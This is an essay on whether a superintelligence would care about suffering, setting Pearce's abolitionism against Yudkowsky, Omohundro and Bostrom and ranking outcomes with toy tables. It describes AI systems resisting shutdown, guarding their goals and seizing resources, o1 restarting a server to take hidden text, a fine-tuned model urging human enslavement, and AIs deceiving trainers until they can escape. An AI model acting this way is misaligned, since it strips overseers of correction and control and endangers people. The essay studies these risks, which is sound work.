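The agent then learns exactly how much pain each plan would cause. The quarry would cause none, while the marsh would cause 10,000 hours of agony whether or not the mine succeeds. The agent also knows which animals would suffer and how badly. Its description of each outcome now includes the hours of agony as well as the number of paperclips. But the score depends only on the paperclips, so the marsh still scores 1,200,000 and the agent still chooses it.

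The pain matters to this agent only if it affects the number of paperclips. If the animals' cries would bring inspectors who had a 50% chance of closing the mine before it produced anything, the value of the marsh would fall to 600,000 paperclips and the agent would move to the quarry. An observer might mistake this for compassion, but if the agent could build a soundproof fence that reduced output by 100,000 paperclips, the marsh would be worth 1,100,000 and the agent would return to mine there.

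| What the agent knows or can do | Quarry | Marsh | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip yields only | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | Marsh |
| Also the exact amount of pain | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | Marsh |
| Also that cries may bring inspectors | 900,000 | 600,000 | Quarry |
| Also how to build a soundproof fence | 900,000 | 1,100,000 | Marsh |

A different agent might count each hour of agony as a loss of 50 paperclips. Learning about the pain then takes 500,000 off the value of the marsh and leaves 700,000, so this agent chooses the quarry even when no inspectors are coming. The fence would not change its choice, since the animals would suffer just as much behind it. Both agents have the same information about the animals and make the same predictions, but they choose differently because only one started with a utility function that counted pain.

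The paperclip agent would not rewrite its utility function to match the other agent's, for the reason Häggström gave. It would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would result in 300,000 fewer paperclips.

If the agent also learned, as moral realists expect, that the pain is bad, this information would change its choice only if its utility function gave weight to doing what is right. Pearce holds that fully knowing a pain means feeling it, so he has to deny that the two-part scheme can describe a mind that really understands pain.

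Yudkowsky made the same point with a story in 2008. He imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The creatures have never been able to state their rule, but a human reader notices that the correct sizes are all prime numbers. Some of the creatures are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would make only correct heaps, because they think getting heaps right is what intelligence is for. The reader can see that a superintelligence would easily work out which heaps they approve of but have no reason to make any. The story shows how easily a species could mistake its own values for a product of intelligence. It does not prove that caring about suffering is like caring about pebbles, and Pearce would say that agony matters in a way that heaps do not.

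### Basic drives and instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an indifferent superintelligence would not leave us alone. In his view, an advanced AI would have certain tendencies whatever its goals were, unless its designers counteracted them. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a robot built to play chess would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

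His reasoning fits the formula for expected value. A switched-off robot wins no games, so staying on scores higher than allowing itself to be switched off. A robot with more computers searches more positions and wins more often. Nobody needs to program in a fear of death or a love of power, because the robot can work out that staying on and getting more computers both lead to more wins.

Omohundro also expected AI systems to protect their utility functions. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it to enjoy burning them. The agent can predict that its altered self would destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so it would go to great lengths to prevent the change. He allowed that an agent might sometimes alter its goals, such as to make a threat believable or because its goals included having goals of a particular kind. The general tendency is still a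 serious problem for the hope that a badly designed superintelligence would improve morally with time, since it would have a reason to resist the improvement.

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of the paper's two theses is the orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong also defended. It holds that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with any goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom included the qualifier "more or less" because a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

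His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some subgoals are useful for achieving so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he pointed out that even an agent with a modest goal might keep using more resources. A machine whose goal was to make exactly a million paperclips could use any amount of extra material and computing power to check that it had counted correctly.

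Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence might not care about suffering. Instrumental convergence explains why one that did not care might kill us, since our bodies, our farmland and the energy we use are all resources. Instrumental convergence also applies to a superintelligence that wanted only to end suffering. It would resist being switched off, because any suffering it had not yet reached would continue, and it would have as much use for resources as the chess robot.

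By the following year the institute was treating this as background. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky summarised its "core theses" about what AIs would want in a short section near the beginning, before turning to how fast intelligence might grow. Some people whose main concern is suffering also accept the argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligent AI would by default be indifferent to our well-being.

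The words "by default" go further than the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Goertzel saw this gap in 2010 when he tried to reconstruct the institute's argument. The first premise in his reconstruction was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. He thought this might well be true, but nobody proposes to build an AI by picking a mind at random. People would design it, teach it and presumably try to make it similar to themselves.

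### Minds that do not keep beliefs and goals apart

The calculation about the marsh works because the agent has one part that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. For a mathematical agent defined this way, it is almost true by definition that learning does not change how it scores outcomes. The serious objection to the institute's case is that a superintelligence might not be divided into these two parts, just as real minds may not be.

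A woman who visits a pig farm might no longer want bacon afterwards. A decision theorist can say that she always gave some weight to the suffering of pigs and has only now learned how much of it there is. Someone else can say that the visit changed her values. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. If the theorist can always choose a utility function afterwards that makes a change in values look like a change in belief, then the claim that learning does not alter goals is as hard to refute with a counterexample as Pearce's claim that full understanding brings compassion, and for a similar reason.

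Peter de Blanc, writing from inside the institute, gave a more technical version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He pointed out that a utility function has to score outcomes in the terms of the agent's model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its old goal may no longer mean anything definite. For example, a machine whose goal is to save as many souls as possible might conclude that there are no souls. It could then give up, or care about minds or living bodies instead, and its utility function does not determine which. So learning can force an agent to revise its utility function, at least when it learns that the world does not contain the kinds of things it cared about.

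Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the institute, argued more broadly in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that intelligence affects values but does not lead to one set of them. She wrote that agents do not usually divide neatly into a part like beliefs, which improves with intelligence, and a part like values, which intelligence leaves alone, because much of a mind lies somewhere between the two.

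Today's AI systems seem to support her description. A language model is a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody has found a separate utility function in it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions about other things, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. Training the model on insecure code had also changed how it behaved towards people, apparently because it had picked up something more like a character than a coding habit.

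The institute's defenders can fairly reply that this kind of entanglement does not favour kindness. The model that Betley and colleagues trained became worse. If learning can alter goals, it might make a superintelligence more compassionate, less compassionate, or more interested in something we have never thought of, and abolitionists would have to explain why they expect more compassion. De Blanc's machine must find a new goal once its model of the world no longer includes souls, but nothing about that problem favours ending pain as the new goal.

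People could also build a system that keeps its predictions separate from its scores, as programmers have done for decades in chess programs. If such systems could become superintelligent, the original argument would apply to them in full. Omohundro also thought that an AI that could modify itself would want to make its goals explicit and its choices consistent, because an inconsistent agent wastes resources. If so, a superintelligence might come to resemble the agent in the formula even if it began with muddled goals. This last point is more speculative, because humans have always had inconsistent goals and few have tried hard to make them consistent.

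I think the reply succeeds against the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence.

The argument does less to show what a superintelligence trained on human writing would probably be like. Such a system learns human moral concepts, and some of them may shape what it does. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens and how well it lasts as systems become more capable.

### The institute's successor since 2025

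The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has largely shifted its focus from what kinds of mind are possible to how companies make them. In the fullest statement of its position, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers no longer write down a utility function, which the older version of the argument assumed they would get wrong. Engineers instead grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they do not know what most of the numbers do. A system that scores well on hard problems has to get around obstacles, so training tends to produce something that acts as if it wants things. Their example is a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server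 to get hidden text. The server was not running, by mistake, but o1 found a way to start it and took the text.

Training selects for behaviour, and many different wants can produce the same behaviour while training lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. We ended up with a taste for sugar, which once helped with that, and we now satisfy it with ice cream and calorie-free sweeteners. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would have been unlikely to predict the sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be just as loosely connected to what its trainers rewarded, and they think very few such wants would be best satisfied by a world with happy, healthy people in it.

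This is an attempt to close the gap Goertzel noticed, since it gives a reason to expect that the methods people actually use would produce an indifferent superintelligence. It also applies to training for compassion. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever people who describe their pain to it say that they feel better. The model might acquire the goal of reducing suffering, or the goal of getting people to say they feel better, which would have earned the same rewards. A superintelligence with the second goal could achieve it with recordings, or by preventing anyone from complaining.

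The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the argument. Developers can test their models and retrain them when their wants go wrong, whereas evolution had no way to inspect our ancestors' wants and correct them. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, so the link between what it selected for and what we want is sometimes close. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can only test a system while it is too weak to escape or deceive them, and that people would get no second try after the first failure with a superintelligence. This is a strong reason for caution, but it does not support the near-certainty of their title, because nobody has measured how far the wants of trained systems drift as the systems become more capable.

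## Whether ending suffering is the right goal for a superintelligence

If engineers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what they asked, they would still have to decide what to ask for. Pearce wants a superintelligence to serve the well-being of everything that can feel, above all by ending suffering. Yudkowsky has also wanted to end pain, but he thinks that a superintelligence that aimed only to end pain, or only to create pleasure, would destroy most of what makes a future worth having.

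### Happiness and other values

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted pills that would give people the joy of scientific discovery without the work. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock answered that they would be so enjoyable that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

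He was arguing against the idea that people ultimately want only happiness. Pearce finds a weak version of that idea plausible. His 2012 chapter discusses psychological hedonism, the theory that a desire for pleasure or an aversion to suffering motivates every choice, including choices to help others. He concedes that the theory runs into anomalies and circularities when applied universally. But he thinks we are striving for happiness "a lot of the time at least", often under other names, and that more intelligent beings would find better ways to get it.

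Yudkowsky replied that a result of an action need not be the reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, the pain stops, but his main reason for taking it may be to finish the essay. Someone who claims that only happiness matters to us has to show that nothing else about the outcome ever matters.

He did not think art or knowledge has value when nobody experiences it. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room seemed worthless to him. In his view, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He also cared whether people had reached their happiness through their own efforts or someone had secretly arranged it for them, even if they never found out.

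One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's refusal to take the pill showed what he wanted, not what was good for him. Someone who would never take the pill might still have a better life if he took it. The commenter added that many things we seem to want for their own sake lose their appeal once we imagine them bringing no happiness.

Another LessWrong reader later wrote that he valued only happiness. Someone asked whether he would welcome developing dementia in five years if it made him slightly happier and nobody else less happy. Most people presumably would not, and they can't be overlooking the extra happiness, because it is part of the question.

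These reactions may partly reflect people's attachment to whatever life they already have. Another commenter imagined learning that we had already taken the pill, and that our universe was a simulation with its physics altered to make science more fun. People who would choose to stay in that simulation may be less devoted to reality than they thought. The thought experiments are good evidence that many people value things besides happiness, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

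### What a superintelligence might leave out

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a superintelligence that lacked just one of them could still produce a worthless future. His main example was boredom. A superintelligence that shared our other values but never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.

He based this on a familiar problem in AI research, which is how a learning agent should divide its time between trying new things and repeating the best thing it has found. Yudkowsky expected most possible agents to explore for a while and then repeat their best discovery indefinitely. On this view, our desire for constant novelty is a peculiarity of human evolution, and a machine would not have it unless someone built it in.

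He gave two other examples. One was a mind that felt it had helped a friend or found the perfect lover but had done neither. The other was a machine that made real discoveries but felt nothing, so nobody enjoyed them, although he was not sure such a machine was possible.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which appeared in the same Springer collection as Pearce's chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm of the Singularity Institute asked what a superintelligence would do if its programmers told it to maximise pleasure. They answered that this would depend on how the programmers defined the word. If "pleasure" meant the brain activity that makes a sensation enjoyable, the machine could alter everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground was ecstatic. If it meant any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal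 set to maximum. Muehlhauser and Helm took our dislike of such worlds as a sign that we value more than just pleasure.

The world of tiny minds is close to what Pearce calls utilitronium. He accepts that classical utilitarians seem committed to it, but points out that little is known about it. Utilitarians would have to decide, for example, whether a few enormous minds in sublime bliss are better than the largest possible number of specks of mild pleasure.

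Raal raised a further difficulty based on Pearce's view that bits of experience must bind together into a unified mind before anyone can suffer or enjoy anything much. Pearce replied that a universe of "micropixels" of pleasure would differ greatly from one of large, unified blissful minds, and that people would have to solve the binding problem to know which they were making. A superintelligence that filled the galaxy with reward signals nobody felt would therefore fail even by a hedonist's standards.

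Yudkowsky's argument also counts against his own position, because people have different values. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could faithfully follow some weighted average of everyone's morality and still create a future that he found horrifying. If leaving out a single value can ruin the future, Pearce and Yudkowsky each have reason to fear a machine built to the other's specification. The danger is greatest if one machine controls the whole future and pursues its goal relentlessly. A mistake in one machine's goals might do less damage in a world with many competing powers.

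### *Three Worlds Collide*

In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a human starship that meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and consider this a moral duty. The Super Happy People have eliminated pain among themselves, and they are horrified that humans let their children feel it, much as the humans are horrified by the Babyeaters.

The Super Happies propose a compromise in which all three species would change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious, humans would lose the capacity for pain, and the Super Happies would adopt some of the others' values. The Super Happies' technology is far ahead of humanity's, so humans cannot simply refuse.

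Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the change. In the "True Ending", a crew member stuns the ship's leader, and the humans blow up a star to cut off the route to Earth. This saves the rest of humanity from the change but kills about 15 billion people.

Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate his views on "naturalistic metaethics" and rational conduct. Many readers did not share the humans' horror, and one commented that losing the capacity for pain did not seem bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people. A fan writing in All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* noticed that the Super Happies have friends, create new things, make discoveries and enjoy meeting strangers. The usual complaint that a life of pleasure would be empty doesn't apply to them. They are much more like the posthumans Pearce hopes for than like utilitronium.

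A more worried reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which the aliens make their offer, thought it would be hard to remove pain without changing the rest of a person, and that stopping the Babyeaters from eating babies would take away the whole basis of their morality and cooperation. In the human case, Pearce can cite unusually cheerful people who function well, but they can all feel pain, so they are only partial evidence that a whole species could do without it.

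Humans would also have the change forced on them. Pearce's thought experiment about happy aliens leaves this problem out. He asked Vallinder's readers to imagine discovering an advanced civilisation whose members all lived on gradients of bliss, and to consider whether we should urge them to bring back their ancestors' misery. He assumed that hardly anyone would urge this, and concluded that only a bias towards the status quo makes us defend our own suffering.

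But in Pearce's example we would be interfering with the aliens, and in Yudkowsky's the aliens interfere with us. Someone who thinks each species should decide for itself can leave Pearce's aliens in peace and still resist the Super Happies. Abolitionists who want to end only *involuntary* suffering should have some sympathy for this position. This principle is harder to apply to babies and wild animals, because they can't tell anyone what they would choose.

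### Which preferences survive under gradients of bliss

Pearce's main answer to the fear of losing other values is that people could keep them. He asked Vallinder to imagine that one of them loved jazz, the other loved techno, and both had an enhancement that made all music more enjoyable and their favourite kind sublime. They could still argue about which was better, and both would be much happier. In his chapter he says the same of literature and painting. Someone who prefers Shakespeare to romantic novels could keep that preference "while living perpetually in Seventh Heaven".

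He also argues that this plan does not depend on utilitarianism. Aristotelians, Buddhists and people who believe in strict moral duties could all accept it, provided their ethics does not require involuntary suffering to continue. Pearce answered the objection that meaning matters more than happiness by telling Raal that depression tends to drain life of meaning and that pleasure supplies it.

Gradients of bliss deal fairly well with the problem of boredom. A posthuman who had heard the same song a thousand times might drop from +95 to +75 on Pearce's scale and look for a new song. Uniform bliss would give no such signal. Pearce told Vallinder that uniform bliss risked stagnation, because people could lose insight, motivation and any sense of social responsibility. He said it would be prudent to do nothing irrevocable until we understood the consequences.

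Pearce and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether happiness has to be connected to the real world. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Pearce told Raal that retreating into one would be morally repugnant while the world still had serious problems. He saw nothing wrong with it once we had dealt with those, and said he would love to enter one in his old age. Yudkowsky wrote that he would refuse to live in a simulated world even if he could take another pill to forget that it was simulated.

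It is also unclear how much of human life Pearce expects to survive. He called his musical example "reassuringly conservative". In the chapter, he says that talk of keeping our preferences may reassure cautious people, but superhappy life will most likely involve experiences beyond human comprehension. So his plan permits people to keep their tastes and projects but does not ensure that they will. If engineers asked a superintelligence only to end suffering and increase happiness, it would have no reason to preserve jazz unless jazz was the most efficient way to make someone happy. The engineers would have to include people's preferences in the goal, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

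### Human-friendly or sentience-friendly

Pearce objects to the institute's aim of making AI friendly to humans. A human-friendly superintelligence that helped people to eat well might make factory farms more efficient and treat the pigs' pain as irrelevant. In the slides for his 2011 talk, Pearce asks whether we should "lock in" this bias towards our species or aim for a superintelligence that is friendly to all sentient beings. In his chapter, he says more bluntly that a godlike intelligence would no more be specifically friendly to humans than to "Aryans".

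The comparison is fair if "human-friendly" means serving humans at everyone else's expense. But a machine can get its values from people without serving only people, just as a child can learn from her parents to be kind to dogs. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that the wish to embrace strange and alien minds is itself a human value, and that a machine without human values would not have it. On this view, engineers who want a sentience-friendly superintelligence must get the friendliness from humans. Pearce would disagree, since he thinks any mind that can feel pain experiences it as bad.

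Pearce's worry about bias still applies to machines that learn from us. Most people dislike cruelty to animals and also eat them, so it matters which of these attitudes the machine adopts. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that such a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This might end factory farming but would not guarantee it, and pigs' interests would count only to the extent that humans cared about them.

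A sentience-friendly superintelligence could be bad for humans, and Pearce doubts that it would want us around in our present form. He writes in the chapter that many transhumanists are aiming for the extinction of Darwinian life, "just not framed in such apocalyptic and provocative language". He again compares the change to children growing up.

Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects. In his slides, Pearce asks whether we should aspire to become "super-Jains" and answers "ultimately, yes". He suggests that posthumans may stand to humans as we stand to insects. Several slides later, though, he wonders whether a "hug" from a benevolent AI with a classical utilitarian ethic might turn us into utilitronium. Whether humans would be safe with a sentience-friendly superintelligence therefore depends on which moral theory it follows.

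### Ranking three outcomes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a superintelligence can bring about one of three outcomes:

- A is a human civilisation with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.
- B is utilitronium, with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering.
- C is an empty world, with neither.

A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, while a strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering. Someone who also values persons and their projects might add a bonus (here 2,000 units) to the classical total if the outcome contains people living lives of their own.

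| Outcome | Classical utilitarianism | Strict negative utilitarianism | Persons and projects also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human civilisation | 90 | −10 | 2,090 |
| B: utilitronium | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C: empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking | B, A, C | B and C tie, then A | A, B, C |

Only the third view ranks the human civilisation first, and only because the bonus is larger than 910, the gap between A and B on the classical score. If the superintelligence found a way to make utilitronium with 10,000 units of happiness, even a bonus of 2,000 would not keep the human civilisation first. Ranking every world with persons above every world without them would avoid this, but it would also rank a civilisation in constant agony above utilitronium, which few people would accept.

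Less strict negative utilitarians can prefer A to the empty world. If they count each unit of suffering five times, A scores 100 − 50 = 50 and the empty world scores 0. If they count it ten times, the two worlds tie, and at any higher weight the empty world scores higher. Utilitronium scores higher than A whatever the weight.

Pearce would want to add a fourth outcome, a civilisation whose members are motivated by gradients of bliss. Suppose it has 800 units of happiness and no suffering. It scores 800 for the classical utilitarian, second only to utilitronium. It ties for first for the strict negative utilitarian, and comes first on the third view with 2,800. This helps explain why Pearce thinks people with very different ethics could support such a civilisation.

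He told Raal that even classical utilitarians could get nearly all they wanted if such a civilisation survived as a bubble in a vast expanse of hedonium. If the bubble used one hundredth of the available matter, it would contribute 8 units and the hedonium 990, for a total of 998, against 1,000 for hedonium alone. A human might happily give up the last two units, but a superintelligence that maximised the total would convert the bubble as well. Pearce's compromise works only with a superintelligence that can accept slightly less than the maximum.

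### The empty-world objection

Strict negative utilitarians rank an empty world above one with people in it because it contains less suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection in 1958, in a short reply to Karl Popper, who had suggested that public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People would suffer to some extent if they lived, so a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering ought to use the weapon, but Smart thought that doing so would be clearly wicked.

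Pearce accepts what the theory implies about the imaginary case, and told Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering. He defends the theory partly by comparing it with classical utilitarianism. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the torment of one child, and Pearce thinks no amount of happiness could justify that. He also imagines a genie who offers to increase his pleasure enormously if somebody else's suffering grows too, but more slowly. A classical utilitarian has to accept the offer, which Pearce calls "morally obscene".

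He also argues in the chapter that classical utilitarianism may threaten intelligent life more than negative utilitarianism does. After suffering ends, a negative utilitarian has no further duties, while a classical utilitarian still has to turn everything into utilitronium. This is true once suffering has ended, but Smart's ruler has to decide while people are still suffering.

Pearce gave a practical answer, using the example of a blissful utopia in which one person will suffer a single pinprick unless someone painlessly destroys the whole civilisation. He said that fear of such destruction would cause far more distress than the pinprick, so a negative utilitarian should make everyone feel safe and allow the pinprick. He supports laws that protect life for the same reason, though he admitted that this reasoning needed more work. He also said that once people make exceptions for a pinprick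 or a mild toothache, pure negative utilitarianism becomes a messier view that only leans towards it.

This is a good reason for human governments not to kill people painlessly, because the public would find out and be terrified. It is a much weaker reason for a superintelligence, which might be able to kill everyone at once without warning, before anyone had time to be afraid.

In his chapter, Pearce suggests another reason for humanity to survive: our descendants could look after suffering creatures elsewhere in the universe. But a superintelligence could do that itself after we were gone.

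He recognises that people who hold his view could be dangerous. In the chapter he says that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and that compassionate negative utilitarians with expertise in bioweapons, nanorobotics or artificial intelligence might well "take direct action". He treats this as a reason to change human nature, since such idealists would have no reason to act if people no longer suffered.

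He also told Raal that abolitionists lose potential allies when they begin by saying they would press the off-switch, and that people can want involuntary suffering to end without being negative utilitarians. Surgeons adopted general anaesthesia without waiting for moral philosophers to agree, and he expects people to accept the end of suffering in the same way, though more slowly. This answers the objection for abolitionism as a political movement, but it doesn't help engineers who have to give a superintelligence a definite goal.

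Pearce may not be a strict negative utilitarian. When Raal said he would choose a universe of utilitronium over a lifeless one, Pearce answered, "Me too." A strict negative utilitarian would rank those outcomes equally, as the table shows, so Pearce's preference suggests that he gives happiness some value, at least as a tie-breaker.

A tie-breaker would not protect the people in outcome A, because they have 10 units of suffering and the empty world has none. It also might not give them time to become the blissful civilisation that Pearce wants. He expects that change to take centuries, and a superintelligence that gave absolute priority to avoiding suffering would count any suffering in the meantime, however minor, as a reason to use the off-switch instead.

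## How abolitionists received the Singularity Institute's warnings

Pearce argued with the institute's supporters and with Yudkowsky on a forum for several years. Jonatas Müller argued on the same forum that a superintelligence would discover that suffering is bad. Other abolitionists may have reacted differently or for other reasons.

### Pearce's ranking of risks

In his 2012 chapter, Pearce held that unchanged human nature, above all male aggression, threatens the future more than runaway AI does. He had said something similar in January 2011, in the interview with Vallinder in which he mentioned Yudkowsky's "dark forebodings". There he called alpha-male dominance behaviour "our greatest underlying source of existential and global catastrophic risk" and said it might also be the greatest risk to the transhumanist movement.

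In his talk on empathetic superintelligence that month, Pearce blamed competition between men for war, the oppression of other peoples and species, and much depression. He also applied the institute's vocabulary to humans. One slide is about the evolutionary origins of "unfriendliness" in "organic robots", and on another he asks for the easiest way to disarm a hostile alpha male.

The word "underlying" makes this ranking hard to compare with the institute's. Suppose two rival companies race to build a superintelligence, each skips its safety tests for fear that the other will win, and the machine kills everyone. Pearce would be right to say that male rivalry was the underlying cause, and Yudkowsky would also be right to say that the AI did it.

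Pearce and the institute would disagree about the remedy. Pearce wanted to change human biology, but by the institute's argument, even a team of gentle, cooperative people could give a machine the wrong goal by mistake. Pearce gave no probability for either danger in the talk or the interview, so readers cannot tell from his ranking alone how small he thought the risk from AI was.

### The hamburger and the cow

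In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the institute posted *Decision Theory FAQ*, a long introduction to the theory of rational choice, on LessWrong. One of its examples of a rational agent was Jane, a woman who chooses a hamburger. Pearce later reprinted his side of the argument that followed in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments. He explained there that the use of Jane as a model of rationality "raised my hackles", and that he had not set out to criticise decision theory.

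Pearce objected that Jane was irrational, because her preference for a burger was much weaker than the cow's preference not to be harmed. He thought a rational agent would correct for its bias towards itself, its own group and its own species, so it would not ignore a stronger preference just because it belonged to somebody else. He did not think every creature should count equally, and he thought a cow's preferences should outweigh a mosquito's.

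The first reply distinguished instrumental rationality, which is getting what you want, from epistemic rationality, which is believing what is true, and said that neither includes any rule about what to want. A commenter called pragmatist answered that this assumed there were no moral facts. If it is true that harming cows is bad, pragmatist argued, then epistemic rationality requires Jane to believe it, and it would be odd for her to believe it and harm them anyway. Another commenter, Larks, agreed that a rational person would believe any moral facts that existed, but pointed out that Pearce still had to show that there were some.

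Yudkowsky compared rationality to a procedure that takes any goal and returns the actions with the highest expected score. In his view, a perfect altruist and a paperclip maximiser would reason in much the same way, and both would avoid the sunk cost fallacy. He thought Jane, who wants to eat as many burgers as possible, could work out how to do so from an accurate model of the world, without falsely believing that she is special.

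Pearce denied that Jane's model was accurate, because it left out what it is like to be the cow. Yudkowsky replied that a model is accurate if it makes accurate predictions. He argued that if a paperclip maximiser needed to know "the secrets of your heart" to persuade you of something, it would know them and still want paperclips.

He offered himself as an example. He had written a novel whose villain wants to kill people, and he knew exactly why the villain wanted to. He could even write a speech for the villain about how irresistible the urge felt, but he did not feel it himself.

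The novelist's example shows that someone can understand a motive without acquiring it. It is a weaker objection to Pearce's claim about pain, because Yudkowsky could write about the villain's urge without feeling it, and Pearce thought such detached understanding was incomplete. Pearce said that two agents who shared perfect knowledge of each other's experiences and still disagreed would be like two mirror-touch synaesthetes having a fist fight. He added that, since they were discussing posthuman superintelligence, the honest answer was "boring and lame: I don't know".

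A commenter called Kyre tried to remove the doubt about incomplete understanding by inventing "Cow Satan", a being that has studied the slaughter of cows for centuries and has virtually experienced it. Cow Satan has a better understanding of a cow's wish to live than any cow has ever had, but gives that wish no weight. Kyre asked whether it would be irrational for Cow Satan to eat a burger.

Pearce replied that Cow Satan could not exist because the idea contained a hidden contradiction, but he did not derive it. He asked why mirror-touch synaesthetes don't wantonly harm each other. Even if none ever did, that fact about some humans would not make an indifferent mind logically impossible.

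In the same comment, Pearce was at his most certain that understanding rules out cruelty, but he repeated his concession that an unfeeling machine, which would lack that understanding, might kill us. He wrote that he did not mean "to discount the problem of Friendly AI".

### Pensions, slaves and ants

Yudkowsky thought that the real disagreement was about moral realism. Pearce answered that he did not need moral realism, and gave two examples.

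One of Pearce's examples was a person who raids her own pension fund. Her future self will badly want not to be poor, and most people would call it irrational to ignore that wish just because she can't feel it now. Pearce thought she would make the same mistake by ignoring someone else's stronger wish because she couldn't feel it.

The other example was a pair of slave owners, Jill and Jane, neither of whom believes in moral facts. Each knows that her slaves want freedom more than she wants comfort. Jill frees her slaves, while Jane keeps hers because she can feel only her own preference. Pearce thought Jane had wrongly concluded that her slaves' preference mattered less because she couldn't feel it.

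The commenter khafra replied that there are practical reasons to treat a woman and her future self as one agent. A person can make enforceable contracts and compete for resources, which "all sentient beings" cannot do as a group. An agent that gave everyone's wishes equal standing would also tend to lose to agents that did not. Another creature's preference can affect what an agent does only if something connects that preference to the agent's planning. Natural selection gave humans some of these connections, but a paperclip maximiser would have none.

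Pearce answered that how an ideally rational agent should act is a separate issue from what could make anyone ideally rational. This is a fair answer in a debate about ideals, but it concedes a lot in a debate about AI, because the institute was predicting what a powerful machine would do. If a machine can be powerful without being rational in Pearce's sense, a proof that ideal agents are kind would not show that the machine is safe.

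The most awkward example came from a commenter called notsonewuser, who used to burn ants with a magnifying glass. He sometimes felt guilty, but he also enjoyed it, partly because the ants were suffering. He accepted that somebody could rewire his brain to make him feel empathy for insects, but said he did not want that.

Pearce told the commenter that he enjoyed the ants' panic only because he wrongly represented it as a source of fun, and compared refusing the rewiring to refusing to learn quantum physics. The commenter later conceded that he could not rationally claim his pleasure outweighed the ants' pain when he couldn't feel it. But he said he would still refuse the rewiring, and if that made him irrational, he didn't see why he should want to be rational.

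An AI could be in a similar position. If a paperclip maximiser predicted that feeling agony would make it care less about paperclips, it would have a good reason never to feel any. It would go on making paperclips, even though Pearce could say that it was choosing ignorance.

### Yudkowsky's explanation of Pearce's view

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why the opposite view seems so obvious to people who hold it. His account goes roughly like this:

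1. A human brain marks some experiences as things to seek, and this mark is part of how it controls behaviour.
2. From the inside, the mark does not seem to be a fact about one's own brain. It seems to be part of happiness itself.
3. When people imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, they use their own brains to do it. The mark comes along, so they imagine the other mind wanting happiness too.
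4. A mind built differently could know everything about the mark and not be moved by it.

He agreed with Pearce that happiness is objectively important, but did not think that knowing this would move every possible mind. He wrote that he had rejected the idea of universally compelling facts in 2003, when he understood where the feeling of compulsion came from. In his 2008 account, he could not remember the year.

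Yudkowsky was less polite about Pearce's confidence. He wrote that innocently wondering whether happiness must move all minds was different from asserting it without being able to explain, step by step, how such a mind would reach its decisions. He conceded that Pearce's crusade for the happiness of all life should count in his favour, and said he would be willing to drink a Pepsi with him.

Pearce replied with evidence from neuroscience. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire. Researchers can also separate the two by acting on different chemical systems in the brain, one mainly involved in liking and the other in wanting. If people can feel blissful while wanting nothing, happiness cannot simply be the brain's signal to repeat an action.

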